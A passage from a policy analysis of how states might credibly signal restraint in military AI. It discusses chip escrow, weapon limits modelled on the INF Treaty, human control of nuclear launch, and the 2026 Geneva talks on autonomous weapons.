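The United States could create a reducible cost by placing many of its AI chips in escrow, housing them in a country it didn't control and using them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. Chips suit an escrow better than money because the United States could leave them there indefinitely and still benefit from them. But a state with a decisive advantage might recapture the chips or no longer need them. Somebody else might also destroy them, as the Iranian strikes in the Gulf showed. Military adoption of AI has a mixed effect, because an army that relied on the chips would lose more by forfeiting them but would also be much less willing to send them abroad.

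"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Rivals would have to confirm that the limits were real, that they covered enough of the arsenal to matter and that the owner couldn't get around them by faking an attack. A simpler version would disable a weapon if it entered a particular country's territory, which requires only detecting the weapon's location and is easier than determining who started a war. Nuclear weapons already have locks to prevent unauthorised use, although these restrain individual officers and leave the government free to fire.

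Automatic degradation would weaken a state's own armed forces if it struck first, without anyone having to decide to punish it. For example, a switch might cut the power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure, because UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The main danger is a false alarm. An enemy that could forge evidence of an American first strike could switch off part of the American armed forces, and the forgery would be more tempting if those forces relied more on AI.

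### Can a state signal by what it buys?

None of the speculative mechanisms will be ready for the forces that states are building now. Rivals will therefore try to judge a state's intentions from the forces themselves, but purchases reveal very little about them. A restrained state that fears attack and an aggressive state that seeks to dominate both want better drones and planning software, and both have reason to describe the purchases as defensive. In the game, the two kinds of state send the same signal, so the rival keeps its earlier beliefs.

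Forgoing a weapon could be more informative if the weapon is much more useful for dominating a rival than for resisting one. A restrained state would then sacrifice little by forgoing a weapon that an aggressive state would need. Mazarr makes a related suggestion when he adds visible restraint in using new AI capabilities to his proposed pledges.

How quickly a state could build the weapon it forgoes matters as much as which weapon it is. If the state could build it as soon as it gained a decisive advantage, forgoing it now is only a sunk cost, which an aggressive state would accept to avoid an attack. If the weapon would take years to build and rivals would see the work, forgoing it comes closer to a foreclosure guarantee. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design must be manufactured, which is reassuring here, at least until AI makes factories much faster.

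Hickey thinks limits on weapons platforms are more workable than limits on general models, and cites the INF Treaty as an example. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could count missiles, check serial numbers and watch the banned ones being destroyed. The treaty was possible because both governments considered these missiles destabilising and were confident they could recognise them. Washington and Beijing have no shared list of dangerous AI weapons.

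A modern version might limit long-range drones or missiles that could carry AI-guided warheads. Inspectors could count those, but Hickey admits they would struggle to confirm which model a weapon was running, since engineers can easily change the software. The limit would therefore have to apply to the hardware.

A state might reassure its rival most by forgoing software that finds mobile nuclear launchers. Such software would be very useful to a state that hoped to disarm its rival, but less useful to one that only wanted to defend itself. But the rival couldn't see that the software was missing. Hickey suggests that a state might even hide test results showing that its model could detect the launchers. Visible weapons, such as drones and missiles, are useful to almost any army, so a restrained state would lose a good deal by giving them up.

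Such limits might also become outdated. Perry World House argues that this worry is often overstated, because armed forces adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. They have usually been slow to adopt new technology, but Hegseth's order to deliver new models within 30 days of release is meant to speed this up.

### Human control of nuclear launch

The most widely accepted limit on military AI is that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds statements supporting this limit from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and similar ones from India and Pakistan. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the limit together in November 2024. The Trump administration repeated the American policy in May 2026, promising always to keep a human "in the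 loop" when informing and carrying out the president's decisions.

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch is nearly worthless as a signal that a state will not seek dominance, because a strong state gives up almost nothing by making it. A government seeking dominance would want to keep the launch decision for itself as much as any other government would. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* called the agreement between Biden and Xi "low-hanging fruit" for this reason. Perry World House likewise observes that governments have found AI-controlled launch easy to disavow but have made no formal commitment to renounce it. They are therefore unlikely to formalise a more demanding promise soon.

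A weaker state may give up more by promising not to automate nuclear launch. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automation. Automation might appeal to a state that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack. If such a state verifiably gave it up, its rivals would learn something important about its willingness to accept risk, but little about whether it sought dominance, because a state that needs a dead hand is worried about other states dominating it.

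The term "human control" is also vague. It could mean that a person "in the loop" must choose and authorise each target, or that a person "on the loop" only supervises and can intervene. As of July 2026, the nuclear powers had not agreed on any definitions and were not discussing how to enforce the principle, according to the Arms Control Association. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) also found that states lacked a common understanding of the term.

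The pledge still has a point, because it is meant to prevent accidents. But the Arms Control Association calls it "woefully insufficient" even for that purpose in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. A president could base the final decision on a mistaken AI warning, and a human analyst failed to catch the false report about a Chinese ship.

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen is potentially much broader. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Taken literally, this would rule out drones that pick their own targets, and both armies would have to give up weapons they are working on. Udinmwen describes the agreement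 as covering only major decisions, which would require little change from either army.

US actions since then suggest the narrower reading. Ten days after Bessent spoke, a Pentagon memo set the timetable for the new Autonomous Warfare Command. The command could keep people in charge of its drones, so the memo doesn't prove bad faith. But a Chinese analyst looking for a credible signal would find that the United States hadn't yet given anything up.

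### The Geneva talks

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are a harder test because armed forces want them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members, restricts particular weapons for humanitarian reasons. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, its members gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. They put off deciding whether it would be binding.

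Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents could block them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers the weapons. *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report published by Chronicle.lu, also lists Israel as an opponent. The Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, while a diplomat who wanted new laws said it "could have been much worse".

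If a state opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, its rival can't infer much about whether it seeks dominance. A restrained state that expects to face swarms of drones may oppose a ban because it thinks only autonomous defences could react in time, and an aggressive state would oppose one because it wants the weapons for attack. Accepting a ban would be more informative, because a major power that gave up these weapons would put itself at a real military disadvantage. But a restrained state would suffer that disadvantage too, so a general ban is an inefficient way to tell the two apart.

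Verification would also be difficult, because the same drone can wait for a pilot's approval or attack without it, depending on its software. A state could keep to a ban through years of peace, then lift the restriction with an update on the first day of a war. Under the power-shift problem, the state's promise would be least reliable when it had the most to gain from breaking it.

States might do better with a narrower agreement that bans large, easily recognised autonomous systems able to strike deep inside a rival's territory but allows short-range defences. A state that wanted only to protect itself would lose relatively little, and rivals could check compliance by counting factories, launchers and test flights. The ban would not stop a state from seeking dominance through research, but it would remove one quick way to turn a research lead into a disarming attack.

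The Geneva experts work on the laws of war, and many of the campaigners are chiefly concerned with weapons that attack people, so any text that emerges may protect civilians without addressing the balance of power. It may also arrive late, because the Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin work more than a year before the experts' mandate runs out. By then it will be harder for the United States to give up autonomous weapons as a gesture of restraint.
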